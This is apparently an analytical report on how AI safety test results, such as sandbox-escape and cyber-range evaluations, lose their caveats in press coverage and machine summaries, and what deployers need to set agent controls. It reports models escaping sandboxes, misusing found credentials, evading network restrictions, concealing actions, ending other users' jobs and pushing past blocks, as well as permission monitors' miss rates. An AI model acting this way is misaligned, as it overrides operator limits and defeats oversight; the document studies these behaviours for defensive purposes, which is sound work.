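Other coverage chose different numbers from the same test. Loupia (2026) referred to "1,700 traps" in a French headline, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, which made clear that these were not ordinary jobs. The summary under the headline compares the misuse rates with 25.8% for Mythos 5, which suggests rapid progress, but it leaves out how often the newest models got outside the sandbox. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, included the weakened sandboxes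 and both ranges in a one-sentence summary. The article appeared on a small Pakistani technology site, which reported the figures better than many larger outlets report such figures.

Which rate a deployer needs depends on what is outside its sandbox. If the model could reach customer records there, the deployer should care about every time it leaves the sandbox, because merely viewing those records could breach a confidentiality agreement. The misuse rate matters more if there is little of value within reach. Dividing the misuse rate by the rate of leaving the sandbox shows that between 2% and 8% of exits ended in misuse.

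Chance has little effect on Siren's rates. If a model ran 1,700 scenarios once each, luck would move a rate of 32% by only about two percentage points either way. The Institute's 8.2% is far less precise, but Siren's scenarios are artificial. In *When an agent can escape*, the blogger claudenews (2026) repeats Anthropic's caution that the rates do not predict how often this happens in real use, and that newer models may behave better because they suspect a test. claudenews also argues persuasively that the results still deserve to be taken seriously, because agents constantly meet Siren's temptations at work, such as a missing credential or a task that has reached a dead end. Siren is therefore a better guide to which situations are dangerous than to how often they arise.

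### Twelve wins and the fastest run

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the Institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

"Completed" is a fair qualification here. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the rate to 92% and barely change the finding. The method that limits VectorCertain's claim of 100% also works in reverse. It shows that even with 12 successes out of 12, the model's true success rate could be as low as 74%, which would still worry most security teams.

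The conditions matter more than the arithmetic. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, has the fullest list of them in the press:

- The Institute had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system responding to the attack.
- A misconfigured router gave the models better starting access than the Institute had intended, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.
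- The Institute had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September onwards.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services and no real users.

Most of these conditions helped the models, but Zorz also reports the Institute's view that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. The 12 out of 12 result is therefore neither a worst case nor a typical one. It is strong evidence that the models can attack a well-built network that nobody is defending, without a planted way in. Because the Institute told the models to attack, the result is not evidence of whether they would do so unasked.

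The headline and summary line of a press article reach the most readers. Of seven articles from the first four days of December, two mention there that the safeguards were off: Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Zorz, EconoTimes and three others do not. None of the seven mentions the absence of defenders or the head start in those lines. Some give more detail in the text that follows. Thesis9 states all three conditions in its opening paragraph and adds that the result doesn't mean anyone can point the public version at a real company and get in.

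Like the press coverage, the abstract of the Institute's own technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is incomplete. It mentions the disabled safeguards but neither of the other two conditions. A consultant who reads only abstracts would pass on the same omission.

Like the headline about 32%, some headlines about time used an extreme result in place of a typical one. Constantin's headline and that of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, both include "in five hours". The fastest of the 12 runs took five hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin gives the medians further down. A defender may want to plan for the fastest attack, but has to know that it is the fastest. A security team that needs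 eight hours to notice an intruder would be too late for the five-hour run but might still interrupt one of median length.

Benchmark.pl's Polish headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". It gives the fastest time, uses the public product's name for a pre-release model with its safeguards off, and could lead readers to think the British state was the victim, though the summary line makes clear that this was a test. Kovacs's headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026), is just as lively but identifies the event as a test.

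The most useful detail for a company setting its defences may be that the models succeeded even though automated protection was running on the machines. A company that relies on similar software alone therefore has good reason to add people who watch for intruders and can respond at night. How much those people would help is unknown, because the Institute did not test a network with people defending it.

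## Why do the qualifications drop out?

Most of the journalists and advisers who misdescribed the Mythos sandbox test left out a condition, such as the instruction to escape or the fact that the patched sandbox held, but invented nothing. There are four likely reasons: the institution's own summary may already claim too much, a language model may have written the version people read, the original may be too long or too remote to check, or someone may gain from the stronger story. Researchers have tested press releases and machine summaries on a large scale, but in health and science writing. There are only scattered cases for AI safety documents, too few to measure how much each cause contributes.

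### The institution's own press release

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original scientific papers and the 668 resulting news stories. It looked for advice more direct than the original paper's, claims of cause where the research had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. It used the original papers as the baseline, although they might themselves contain exaggerated claims.

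| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggerations, but they mostly repeated those already in the universities' press releases. Exaggerating brought the universities little extra coverage. Releases that exaggerated a causal claim were covered 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

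Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. News stories were again more likely to exaggerate when the release did for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for animal research (72% against 9%), but not for advice. One reason may be that journalists often add uncontroversial advice, such as telling readers of a hopeful chocolate study not to overindulge. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch replication in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so exaggeration may sometimes help a release get coverage.

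*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from scientific journals to the earlier set and found no sign that caveats put journalists off, although press officers often assume they do. Of the releases with a caveat about cause, 63% got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. When the release had such a caveat, 46% of the news stories included one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. But only about one release in seven contained a caveat, and those releases may have differed from the rest in other ways.

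*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine press offices that tested whether changing press releases changes the news. For each of 312 releases, the researchers suggested more cautious claims, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause, both, or neither. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news where the researchers had planned to suggest one and in 10% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because some offices rejected the suggestions and others were already writing cautiously. When the final release contained a statement, still only 20% of the news included one, compared with 0% when the release had none, though this comparison is no longer randomised. Neither comparison gave evidence that the more careful releases received less coverage.

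Institutions can improve their press releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that causal overstatements in press releases fell after research on health news was published (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*).

In AI, the closest equivalents to a press release are launch posts and abstracts. The AI Security Institute's December abstract fits the pattern, since neither it nor any of the headlines mentioned that the test had no defenders or that the models had a head start. The Mythos card fits less well, because Anthropic said that the escape was requested, yet three of the seven April articles that described the test omitted the request. Some of Anthropic's wording was confusing, but most of that information was lost after Anthropic published the card.

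Sometimes the original report omits the qualification, so even a perfect summary can't include it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The kind of harm named in the testers' instructions changed the results about as much as the choice of model did. Reports often describe those instructions only vaguely, so readers can't tell whether a low number means that the model is safe or that the instructions were narrow.

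### Summaries written by machines

Language models already write some of what deployers read. The Cloud Security Alliance marks notes from its Labs as AI-assisted, and the gentic.news article on the sandbox test was labeled AI-generated. Readers can't tell from these labels whether a model or a person made a particular mistake.

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped the original's limit on who a finding covered, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ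 significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalised.

For the 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by human experts. The machine summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are easy to misread. Suppose a fifth of the human summaries generalised broadly, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, and a rate of

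1.21 / (1 + 1.21) ≈ 55%

That is less than three times the human rate, yet the abstract uses the phrase "nearly five times more likely". Public accounts of the study then dropped more of its qualifications. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% came from one model under one prompt, and the study measured whether summaries made broader claims than the originals, not whether they were false. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the fivefold figure to all 4,900 summaries and to Llama, though the comparison with experts covered only 600 summaries, none of them from Llama.

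Those models are now old, but newer ones have related faults. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as newspaper copy and measured whether the result sounded more or less certain than the source. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 56% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 46% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Most of the changes by Claude and Gemini added certainty, but only about a third of GPT-5.4's did. Journalists writing about the same findings changed it in 24% of cases, though they had not worked from the same instructions. In an early test on whole abstracts, smaller models altered only 15% to 25% of claims, but they added certainty at least three times as often as they removed it.

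A possible cause is that models favor general statements more than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred unquantified claims for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them. The evidence closest to AI safety documents comes from *SciZoom* (2026), which covers machine learning papers. After language models came into wide use, hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in the papers' abstracts, while assertive words remained about as common. This drop would be expected if models were removing hedges, but it doesn't prove that they were.

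Losses can also build up when one summary is based on another. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through chains of 100 AI retellings. Of 26 details, about nine survived on average. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared, mostly within the first 20 steps. Readers in the wider experiments rated the retold texts as more credible than the originals. The details that disappeared are the kind a deployer needs, although no safety finding goes through 100 retellings, and the instruction to pass on "the important parts" encouraged cuts.

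Some results are favorable. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared expert summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation with summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, and found no significant differences. Each model produced each summary only once, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

A consultant who uses a model to summarise a system card can reduce the risk by giving it specific instructions. Belem and colleagues cut the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42% by telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty. A general request for accuracy may not help, since the odds of overgeneralising nearly doubled when Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies.

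A separate check may work better. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied 40 new research questions. The systems said 43 times that a cited paper almost or fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had them check those papers as a separate task, they rejected 31 of the 34. More capable models judged the papers more accurately, but their ordinary answers were further from their own judgements. The equivalent for a system card would be to have the model compare each sentence of a finished briefing with the relevant passage of the card. Nobody has published a test of this on safety documents.

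### Long documents, read second-hand

Readers can easily miss something in a card of more than 240 pages, and knowing one developer's card helps little with reading another's. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names across the model cards it examined. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

But length cannot be the whole explanation, because reporters do read footnotes. The detail about the researcher's sandwich in the park comes from one, as Landymore mentions in his article. None of the seven articles used the footnote about the model's weights, which was just as hard to find but made a weaker story.

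Working from the original card seems to help writers keep the qualifications. Nelson Mullins used the card and described the test accurately, while the Cloud Security Alliance cited press reports instead and contradicted itself. But the Institute for Security and Technology also had the card and still left out the request. Three texts with different purposes are too few for a firm conclusion.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, at least in some fields. The study used one model and one publisher's journals. If the same holds for system cards, anyone who gives a model only the executive summary will get a more confident briefing than the full text supports.

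### Are the warnings marketing?

Journalists want attention and vendors want sales, so both have a reason to prefer the stronger version of a finding. VectorCertain's claim of 100% fits that motive, although Netskope also had a product to sell and kept its claims measured. The press's preferences may also affect which dangers it covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage concentrates on tangible harm to society, while researchers more often write about technical failures. Deliberate misuse ranked second among the risks in the news and third in research papers, a small difference that would still favour a story about hackers over one about an agent's permissions.

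Most of the health studies found that exaggeration brought no clear gain in coverage, which counts somewhat against the incentive explanation. But they counted stories, not readers or sales, and people may also exaggerate because they believe it works. For AI safety documents, the effect of incentives is still an inference.

Developers' interest is more complicated, because a frightening model sounds powerful and a company that holds it back sounds responsible. Landymore wrote that the limited release of Mythos Preview could be responsible development or "an expertly-executed hype maneuver". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb while selling them a shelter. The academic paper *Security practices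 in AI development* (2025) makes a similar charge, treating red teaming partly as theatre. A company that acknowledges a danger and shows that it is already acting supports its image as a safe and responsible innovator.

Altman was talking about a competitor, and the same month he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. People with no commercial stake also took the danger seriously. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of the field, thought the model's hacking skills called for urgent international cooperation. The AI Security Institute's later results with OpenAI's models are outside evidence that such skills are real.

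Landymore also found it suspicious that Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. The two claims are compatible, because a model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if it can do much more damage when it does misbehave.

Defenders of the developers point out that the same documents report embarrassing failures. This defense is weaker than it looks when the failure is an escape, because an escape also advertises the model's skill. It is much stronger for failures that only make the company look careless and don't help sell a model, such as Anthropic overlooking test records or OpenAI's on-call staff letting a test continue after an alert.

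Anthropic also published the result that most weakens the frightening reading of Mythos Preview, which is that the sandbox held once it was patched. A company that only wanted to frighten people would have left that out. But a company can both believe its warnings and profit from them. Because its motives are hard to establish from its documents, a deployer is better off asking which of its claims an outsider has checked.

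### When a simpler version is good enough

A board deciding whether to give an agent access to the company's servers can't work through a 245-page report in an afternoon. The developer can't make the decision for it either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, deliberately leaves out whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and on local law. Someone therefore has to simplify the findings for the board. Even Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science easier to understand, provided the evidence supports them.

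An alarming summary may also prompt work that a careful one would not. A company might patch its sandbox and remove spare credentials after reading that Mythos "broke free". Its reason would be partly wrong, but the summary is defensible in this case because the work takes little effort and is worth doing whether or not anyone told the model to escape.

A summary without its qualifications fails when the missing condition would have changed the decision, for instance when a board bans useful agents because it thinks no sandbox can hold them. Sumner and colleagues suggest that conflicting claims, each made with great confidence, could reduce trust in medical research. Repeated alarms could plausibly reduce trust in security warnings too.

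The need to be brief is a poor excuse for the worst omissions. This summary takes only 19 words: "Told to escape, an early version got out of a test sandbox; in another test, a patched one held." It leaves out nearly everything in the card, but a board can still learn from it that patching is worth paying for.

Who simplifies a finding also matters. A security chief who has the conditions can drop those that don't apply to the company's agents. A reporter or vendor earlier in the chain has to guess which ones apply, and later readers can restore what was removed only by returning to the original. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked a model to rewrite the final version in each chain for a human reader, the average number of surviving details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

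## What does a deployer need to know to set its controls?

A company that gives an agent access to its systems has to decide what the agent can reach, which passwords, keys and other credentials it holds, which actions need a person's approval, what the logs record and which actions the company can undo. Security teams make the same choices for contractors and ordinary software.

One control can partly make up for another. A company with a tested backup can let an agent edit files freely, but a company without one should approve deletions or keep the agent away from the files. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to end one test job that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended all the similar jobs on the server, including other people's. If its account had been limited to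 that researcher's jobs, it could not have ended anyone else's. An approval step might also have caught the mistake, but a log would only have shown afterward whose jobs had ended.

### Ten facts that change a setting

Working back from these choices, a deployer needs ten facts about any reported test or incident.

1. The model version. Limits that suit one version may be too loose or too tight for the next, so the version determines whether a finding should change what the company's agent can reach at all.
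2. The product or test set-up. If the developer tested something other than the product on sale, the company can't assume that the product's approval prompts and logs will work as they did in the test, and may have to supply its own. Published results often lack such details. *Evaluation Cards* covers more than 100,000 of them, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.
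3. The instructions given. If someone told the model to break out, the result is a reason to strengthen the barrier. If nobody did, it is also a reason to take away spare credentials and require approval for that kind of action.
4. The access granted. If the agent misused a password that its operators had given it, the company should issue narrower ones. If the agent found the password by itself, the company should search its own machines for others.
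5. Whether the safeguards were on. A company that has the developer's filters and command checks switched on may need fewer approvals than a test without them would suggest. A company that runs the model in its own software may not have those checks at all.
6. Which barrier failed and which held. This affects what the agent should be able to reach and where the security budget goes. A flaw in the sandbox calls for patching, an open connection for an audit of the settings, and a permitted service that became an exit for limits on that service.
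7. The rate and its denominator. These determine how much to log and how often someone should read the alerts. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, or attempts at a task, and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one try in five worked. At those rates, 2,000 similar jobs a day would bring one try a day and one success every five days. Ordinary work differs from training, so this is only a rough guide to staffing.
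8. Severity and reversibility. These determine which actions need approval and what to back up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale of harm on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A company could require approval above some point on a similar scale.
9. What the developer has fixed. This tells the company when it can lift a temporary restriction on access. A fix may only reduce a problem, though. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. That is a good reason to keep a second control behind it.
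10. What the developer advises. Anthropic's April advice about hard-to-reverse work, for example, becomes an approval rule for deletions, payments and publication. But the developer doesn't know which of the company's systems lack a backup.

The Mythos Preview card contains most of these facts about its sandbox findings, on fewer than ten pages scattered between pages 13 and 66. A consultant who knew what to look for could collect them in an hour or two.

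### A coding agent with network access

Suppose that in April 2026 a software firm runs a coding agent on Claude Opus 4.6, and the firm's security chief has time to read only one document before setting the agent's controls. The agent works in a sandbox but can use the internet to download software packages and read documentation. To save time, a programmer has given it a password that lets it change all of the firm's code and its live customer database.

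| Choice | After a headline about an escaped AI | After a briefing on faster patching | After the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Bans the agent or cuts off the internet | Patches the sandbox, if it is on the list | Patches the sandbox, checks its settings and allows only the sites the work needs |
| Credentials | No change | No change | Removes the database password and limits the agent to the code it is working on |
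| Approval | Every command, if the agent stays | No change | Deleting, publishing and changing live systems |
| Logs | No change | No change | Records blocked attempts where the agent can't edit them |
| Undo | No change | No change | Tests backups that the agent can't reach |

The headline prompts the most drastic response, but if the chief only cuts off the agent's internet access, the agent can still delete customer records, because the database is inside the firm's network. The agent would also lose access to packages it needs. Anthropic found that when a sandbox was too restrictive for the task, Mythos Preview sometimes tried to start the job with looser permissions.

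A briefing on patching, like KPMG's in April, leads to useful work, but patching doesn't stop an agent that has the database password from wiping the database.

A chief who has read the card can keep the agent and still make the firm safer. Anthropic reports that the bypass attempts it detected were never subtle and often failed, so even a simple alert on blocked commands should reveal many of them. Protected logs help with the rarer cases where early versions hid what they had done. The clearest theme in Anthropic staff's feedback on the final model was that it kept going when it should have waited for a person. The firm can tell its agent to stop and report when something blocks it, but shouldn't rely on that instruction alone, because early versions occasionally tried to get around an obstacle after Claude Code had warned them not to.

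The firm uses Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, so it can learn from the card what tends to go wrong, but it can't assume the card's rates apply. An experienced security chief might choose most of these settings without the card, but the card would help them set priorities and argue against a ban.

A good article can give a firm much of what it needs to set its controls. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), written for business leaders after the summer's incidents, advises them to find out what an agent might do once connected to their systems and how quickly they could stop it. It quotes an engineer who warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The subheading refers to agents "breaching test sandboxes", while the text explains that several used an unintended opening.

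### Too much control and too little

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", which some people use to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the approval prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

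A company whose written policy requires approval for every command can end up with very little control, because its programmers may approve nearly every prompt or switch the prompts off. In its August article, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught just six that auto mode had let through, so using both checks would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

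These figures come from a company explaining why it had made auto mode the default for many customers. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose, and might have been more careful at work. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

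The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts would therefore help, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. People may do better with larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests, although they may simply have found more to disagree with in the plans.

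Writing the rules in advance is not guaranteed to work either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote themselves stopped less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

Tight technical limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Slow approvals also delay work. Anthropic says business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the companies that adopted it may already have differed from the rest.

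On this evidence, a company should require approval rarely, mainly for actions it can't undo, and the approval prompt should describe the consequences as well as the command. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Given how often the testers missed a dangerous command, the company should also have a backup in case the reviewer approves one.

### What deployers have, and what they read

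There is little research on how companies use safety documentation, and much of it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of the studies below tracked how a company used a frontier developer's system card to choose the settings on its agents.

In the position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had fields specifically about safety and 106 had an acceptable use policy. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest. Chae and colleagues call many of the safety claims "non-operational". A developer warns that a model may produce harmful content but gives no test, observed failure or conditions, so a deployer could not use the warning to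 set any controls. In the 100 cards covered by *AI Transparency Atlas*, developers also often mentioned limitations and safety tests but rarely described them in depth.

The counts by Chae and colleagues record whether a field or policy exists, which is weak evidence of its quality. They also exclude closed models such as Claude and GPT, whose developers don't release the weights.

People who build on other organisations' models say they want documentation. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who reuse them. Among the reusers, 37.5% rated documentation as critical when choosing a model, compared with 40.3% for the model's size, and 31.6% listed incomplete or unclear documentation among their top three worries. When information was missing, they searched elsewhere, ran their own tests,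 asked other users or picked a different model. Only about 5% of the reusers invited took part, and those who care about documentation may have been more likely to respond.

The same survey found that reusers can miss information that publishers have provided. The two groups disagreed about where to put 16 of 20 kinds of information. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in a general README file, while the largest group of reusers expected them in the model card.

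Developers who want documentation don't always read it. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models. Fourteen described testing for failures, but only five mentioned reviewing information about the model's risks beforehand. Eight relied on the model's supplier to have dealt with those risks. In a survey of 86 others, poor documentation tied with staff shortages as the highest-rated difficulty. Developers may skip the documentation because they expect it to be poor.

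Buyers of finished products can have even less access to the evidence. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a 23-question form that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI systems. Of 39 completed forms, 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure without giving a number. Officials often relied instead on certificates such as SOC 2, which cover a supplier's general security practices but not how its model behaves. Many suppliers had built on another company's model and could not answer questions about it.

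Kuehnert and colleagues found the forms more useful for starting a conversation than for judging a product. A buyer could use the ten facts the same way, asking the supplier for each one and noting which it can't provide. Some buyers may also do better with a shorter document. In an experiment with 235 people (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025), participants judged an AI system faster and produced better work when they had a short card instead of a full report. The report covered the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI, so the result may not apply to a long system card.

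The study closest to the coding-agent example is by Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Practitioners decided whether to permit an action based on its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. They learned what agents do mainly from what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the agent's written reasoning.

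People learn about a model's common behaviour from this kind of experience, but it can mislead them about rare behaviour. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview leaked confidential material onto public web pages in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. At 1,000 completions a day, a programmer would wait at least 500 working days on average, or about two years, to see one such leak.

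## What must developers tell deployers today?

As of December 2026, developers have few legal duties to tell their customers how a model misbehaves. The main rules for the most capable models are the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under these rules, customers generally get the information they need to connect a model to their software, while findings about misbehaviour go to regulators or into public summaries. Some customers in Europe can ask for more, and developers don't have to report some kinds of misbehaviour to anyone.

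### What customers receive in Europe

Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It requires a model's developer to write documentation for "providers of AI systems" who intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model (official text, European Commission, *Article 53*).

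This duty leaves out many deployers. A company that builds a customer-service agent on Claude can claim the documentation, but one whose programmers use Claude Code without modifying it cannot, because it isn't building the model into anything. Since July, the Commission's AI Office has been the only supervisor of products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. But that supervision doesn't entitle the products' users to any documents.

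The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Its eleven items include the model's intended tasks, its licence, the maximum size of its inputs and the origin of its training data. None requires test results, incidents or known misbehaviour. The item most relevant to a deployer's controls covers how the model can interact with outside hardware and software, but not what an agent tends to do with those connections.

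Developers that have signed the Code of Practice can use the European Commission's standard *Model Documentation Form*, which shows who gets each piece of information. Customers get some information that regulators don't, such as a description of the tools needed to integrate the model. Only regulators can ask how the developer checked its training data for bias. The form has no field for safety findings.

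One field could hold a warning, though. In it, the developer lists either the types of system into which customers can integrate the model or the types into which they should not. The second list could include a warning like the one in Anthropic's April card, against giving an agent work that is hard to undo. But a developer that lists only suitable systems has still filled in the form correctly.

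Customers who build on a model can also ask its developer for information. Under the Code's transparency rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces, developers promise to give these customers the extra information they need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product. Developers must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. A model's tendency to search for spare credentials when blocked is plausibly such a limitation, so a company building an agent could send the developer a list of questions covering the ten facts it needs. The developer can still protect its trade secrets, and the two sides may disagree about what information is necessary.

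These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, or impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The same page says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) says that developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. A company still running a model from early 2025 may therefore have to wait longer for its documentation.

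The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, also require instructions for the companies that use them. But the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

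### The report that goes to the AI Office

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers that sign the Code promise the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for models that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Deployers have no right to see this report, though they would learn much more from it than from what developers must give them. The developer must describe what the model can do and tends to do, how the versions on sale differ in risks and safeguards, and what limitations the safeguards have. It must also provide all the test results that bear on systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

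The developer normally gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, with redactions only where national security law requires them. It updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed. Each update includes a log of the changes. A serious incident or a near miss can also require an update.

Developers have to publish at most a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The report concerns large-scale harm, so even the full version might not cover an agent's tendency to delete the wrong files.

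Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office as well, and sometimes to national authorities. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the Code, developers must tell customers how to report an incident, but they don't have to tell them about incidents elsewhere.

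Some findings may reach customers through outside testers. The Code requires developers to give independent evaluators access to the most capable models they have on the market. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless publishing would make the systemic risk materially worse.

### California and New York

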